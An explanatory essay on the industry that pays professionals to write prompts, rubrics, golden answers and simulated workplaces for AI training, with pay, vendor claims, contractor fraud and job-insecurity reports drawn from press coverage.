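*You Could Be Next*, an article in The Verge (Dzieza, 2026), draws on interviews with more than 30 people who do this kind of work. One of them, called Katya in the article, joined a project at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Hundreds of people there were writing prompts that someone might give a chatbot, the ideal response to each prompt, and a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. Each set took several hours to write, and other workers reviewed it.

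A caterer on such a project might work from a prompt for a wedding menu for 120 guests, two of them allergic to nuts, on a budget of $6,000, in a barn without an oven. She writes a menu, then lists her criteria: no dish contains nuts, the total stays within the budget, everything can be served cold or kept warm on a gas ring, and the vegetarians get more than salad.

The menu is useful as a demonstration only while it is better than what the model would write, but the criteria stay useful after that. If next year's model plans a more imaginative meal than hers but ends it with an almond cake, the meal still fails the first criterion. Companies can also use the same list to grade thousands of different menus, including ones she would never have thought of, whereas copying her menu teaches the model one solution.

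Writing the menu is still useful, because planning the meal herself shows the caterer whether the task is possible and may reveal a requirement she would have forgotten, such as the missing oven. The rubric experiment offers similar evidence, since rubrics built from reference answers worked better than rubrics written without any.

Dzieza attributes the demand for criteria to a plateau that worried the industry around early 2025. Training on people's grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code works, which let models learn by trial and error. AI companies then began paying professionals, billions of dollars in total, to write similar checks for law, finance, advertising and other work.

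Criteria wear out as well, but for a different reason. GRPO and similar methods learn from differences between a model's attempts at one prompt. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts contains both passes and failures is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 50% chance of passing each attempt, nearly every group of 16 attempts includes both passes and failures. At 98%, only about 28% of groups do, and at 1%, only about 15%. The model learns nothing from the computing time spent on the other groups. Partial marks for individual criteria reduce this problem, but a task that is far too easy or far too hard still has little value for training.

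Some companies therefore accept only requests that make the current model fail, which workers call "stumpers". One worker, who has a master's degree in linguistics, used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025, the model found the right papers on whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he was lucky to finish one a week. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended.

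People still write complete answers. Dzieza describes workers who take a rubric and write a "golden output" to match it, and others who explain every step behind one in the style of a chatbot's written reasoning. These explanations help because ordinary demonstrations usually leave out some of what the writer considered. But since the workers are imitating a machine, the explanations may not show how a banker or a chemist actually thinks.

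These orders are better read as examples of Lambert's exception for hard problems than as evidence against his summary. If the model fails at the prompt, a good human answer can still be better than the model's. The company might fine-tune a model on that answer, give it to a judge as a reference, or only use it to check that the rubric accepts good work. The writer usually can't find out how the answer is used, and often doesn't know which company ordered it.

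### Simulated workplaces and recorded work

AI companies buy reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic or rubric-based score, where a model learns by trial and error. They use these to teach models work that involves more than writing a document. A caterer, for example, has to write a menu, contact suppliers, check dates and change the plan when the fishmonger cancels.

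硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, breaks such a purchase into a task, an environment and a verifier, which scores the result. In one example, a boss writes only, "I want to go to Shanghai next week to see someone, please arrange it." The model has to search chats, emails and a calendar to find out whom the boss is seeing and when. The vendor builds the mailbox, the calendar and a booking system, and an email sent from the mailbox has to affect the other two. The vendor must also reset everything before the next attempt and keep each attempt's data separate, since thousands may run at once.

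Many vendors still sell demonstrations, which are simpler. A person does the task once, and the vendor records and labels each step. The recording is no help when the model takes another route. If the caterer wrote to only one fishmonger, the recording can't show what a second would have replied. An environment can provide that reply if its builders included a second fishmonger.

Scoring still needs people. A program can confirm that the system sent an email, but the model may have sent it to the wrong person or left out the attachment, and deciding whether the trip suits the boss takes judgement. Experts break such judgements into criteria. 硅星人 reports that some tasks have 40 or 50 criteria and a few have more than 100.

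The environments also need believable contents. In what Mercor calls world-building, groups of lawyers, bankers or consultants play a team at an invented company. One team played a mining firm considering whether to enter the data-centre business and, over several 16-hour days, wrote the hundred or more documents that such a decision would produce. A second team used these documents to find tasks the model couldn't do, then wrote new rubrics and golden answers for those tasks.

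Another approach is to collect files from real jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asked contractors for documents, spreadsheets and presentations from actual jobs, along with the request that led to each one. Contractors had to remove personal and confidential information themselves, with help from a ChatGPT-based tool. In China, the data company Humanlaya looks for the emails, chats and business records of bankrupt firms that had about 100 employees at their peak.

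Nobody produced these files to please a grader, so they avoid some of the distortions of commissioned answers, such as contractors writing briefly because they earn a fixed fee. However, 硅星人 points out that old records show what employees did but rarely why, so vendors have to hire experts to supply the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found the same weakness in examples that showed only good conduct.

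People also correct and criticise what models write. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. They rate and critique the replies, checking among other things that ChatGPT doesn't flatter users or present itself as human. An advantage of these critiques is that they are based on real requests, but users may not expect a stranger to read their conversations.

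### Pay, scale and vendors' claims

Pay for this work ranges from good professional rates to less than the minimum wage. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) describes Stagecraft, an OpenAI project run with Handshake. Its 3,000 to 4,000 specialists, in fields from soil science to commercial flying, earned at least $50 an hour for designing realistic tasks. Two reviewers at Handshake and a third at OpenAI checked each task. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that his company could pay some of the world's best poets $150 an hour to write rubrics and model responses. In China, 投中网's *Kimi实习生开公司，估值快200亿了* (2026) reports rates of 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour for part-time work by experienced professionals. About 5,000 people who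 tagged Instagram videos for a Mercor project earned $21 an hour, and later $16.

Buyers in China pay by the item. Several people who know the industry told 硅星人 that a record of a user's behaviour can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and that a work scenario that includes every operation can cost up to about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400). A company that buys 100,000 items may rework them into 300,000, so it has no reason to order the same kind again. A vendor that has delivered data on one branch of law therefore has to move on to another.

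The best figures on the size of the business are for Mercor. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) cites fundraising documents that the news site The Information obtained. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or around $409 million, which is $2.3 million a day. Mercor says that around 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. If that number held throughout the half-year, they averaged a little over $500 a week, equal to about ten hours' work at $50 an hour. For most of them this is probably a side income or an irregular main income.

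Fundraising documents are a better source than sales pitches, but they are still written to persuade investors. Other claims deserve more suspicion. Mercor estimates that the leading labs have so far obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need, but it sells data and so benefits from a low estimate. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court, but neither claim shows how many of these people worked on a given order.

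Investors evidently expect the demand to last. AfterQuery, another American vendor, had a valuation of $300 million in April 2026 and a reported $3.2 billion by September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*.

AI companies document much less. Meta gave exact counts for Llama 2, while DeepSeek described how people rewrote and checked examples for R1 but not how many they rewrote. For the strongest closed models, outsiders can't work out what share of the training answers people wrote. Mercor's revenue doesn't reveal this either, because it covers rubrics, simulated companies, ratings and tests as well as written answers, and the documents don't break it down.

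A company can at least measure what a purchase is worth to it. If $D$ is the data it already has, $V$ the vendor's delivery and $S$ the score of a model trained on the data in brackets, the value is

$$\Delta = S(D \cup V) - S(D)$$

The result depends on $D$ as much as on $V$. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a critical account of the Chinese market, reports that the same batch may help one developer's model and do nothing for another's. This could happen if the second developer already had similar data, though bad testing may sometimes be the cause. Chinese developers have begun to run such tests on each vendor's data and to ban vendors whose data doesn't help. They don't publish the results, which would be the most direct evidence available on the value of human work.

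### AI-written text sold as human work

When a contractor pastes in a chatbot's answer, judges may well prefer it to the contractor's own writing. But the company that paid for human writing gets text it could have generated itself for a few cents, with no information from outside the model. If the pasted text becomes a reference, the judge may end up checking a model's answers against that model's own mistakes, which Krumdick and colleagues found can be worse than having no reference.

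Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors use AI to do their work on OpenAI's own projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 contractors. He spoke to three of them and obtained internal documents. One said that people used AI all the time and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using it and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

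Reviewers checking whether a writer used AI must not use AI detectors, which the internal guide calls unreliable, or any other AI, including the grammar checker Grammarly. They look for repeated words, machine-like punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They don't tell the writer which signs they found.

Even fairly good reviewers would accuse many innocent people this way. Suppose one submission in ten contains AI text, and reviewers flag 80% of those but also 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, they would flag 80 correctly and 45 wrongly, so more than a third of the people flagged would have written their own work. Nobody has published the real rates. Writers who like dashes and tidy paragraphs have reason to worry, and may deliberately write worse to avoid being flagged.

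Time pressure makes cheating more tempting. A retail expert Dzieza interviewed had to invent inventory dashboards that a model couldn't make. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the software that monitored her computer and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they couldn't answer. Then she had another chatbot make the prompt sound more human.

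Human raters can also be dishonest. One contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox they sometimes chose answers at random or picked the worst one, to sabotage the training. Random choices mostly add noise, which more data can average out. Picking the worst answer on purpose adds bias, but one rater doing this among hundreds probably makes little difference.

The most serious allegations come from China. Z Finance describes an order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, for which a leading Beijing developer paid 5 million yuan, or 50 yuan each. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan per item, a second contractor passed it on at 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who did it got 1.5 to 3 yuan, at most 6% of the original price. Because the buyer inspected only 3% to 5% of such deliveries, the contractors allegedly polished the first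 5% and filled the rest with text generated by scripts.

Z Finance credits this story to 硅星人 and names neither the developer nor the contractors, so it is hard to check. It is also odd, because if 95% of the items were bad, the chance that even ten randomly chosen ones would all be good is $0.05^{10}$, about one in ten trillion. The trick could work only if the buyer inspected items in the order they arrived, or if its inspectors couldn't tell a script's output from an expert's answer. Both are possible, and a developer that needs outside experts to write medical answers may have nobody on its staff who can recognise bad ones.

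Z Finance also makes the broader claim that some vendors run large numbers of accounts on leading models, collect the models' long written reasoning, tidy it up and sell it as premium data. This is easier to believe because it fits the economics. The article also cites Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher, who writes that, apart from a few leading companies that really do hire experts, small data start-ups sell almost nothing but synthetic data, which a person may glance at before delivery. It might be perfectly good as synthetic data, but buyers who believe experts wrote it will trust it where they shouldn't.

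### Sudden cancellations and training a replacement

Katya enjoyed her first project and compared it to having a real job. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days later a supervisor said it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later.

Dzieza traces this pattern to how models improve. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists. Once they have produced a batch, the work stops while the developer trains on it. The developer may then want more of the same, only organic chemistry, biology, or no more data at all. If new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's original quote no longer covers the cost, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster. A Mercor spokesperson told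 Dzieza that this is project-based contract work, which can be extended, paused or ended at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

The Instagram project shows how little bargaining power the workers have. In November 2025, Mercor ended it early, citing changes in scope, and invited the same people to a new project called Nova. The work was identical, and thousands joined even though the pay had dropped from $21 to $16 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in California and some other states. In the six months before Dzieza's article, workers filed three class-action suits against Mercor, arguing that the company controls them too closely to call them independent contractors.

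These conditions also affect the data. Some workers told Dzieza that they turned off the time-tracking software and kept working unpaid because they feared dismissal if they exceeded the target. A company that looks at the logs would conclude that a five-hour task takes three hours, and would set the next target accordingly. Ye and colleagues limited workers to a minute or two per answer to get bad demonstrations, and a vendor with tight time targets can accidentally get a milder version of the same result.

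Many of the workers believe they are helping to automate their own professions. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything* (2026) quotes a contractor on OpenAI's specialist project as saying that "we were basically training AI to replace us". Some had already been replaced. A man whom Dzieza calls Chris drafted episodes of an unscripted television show until the producers let him go and, as he later learned, had ChatGPT write the drafts. He then took a job writing a science-fiction screenplay for an AI company. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, now critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor. "I didn't invent AI and I'm not going to uninvent it," he said, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Futurism.

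The fear is reasonable, but the data business alone is weak evidence for it. A model that passes every rubric a screenwriter can devise has learned the part of the job she could write down, and the GDPval results suggest that clients often leave a good deal unwritten. Such a model does quickly end the demand for more rubrics of that kind. When Dzieza's article appeared in March 2026, the linguist had gone five months without a new project. The advertisements he found were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.
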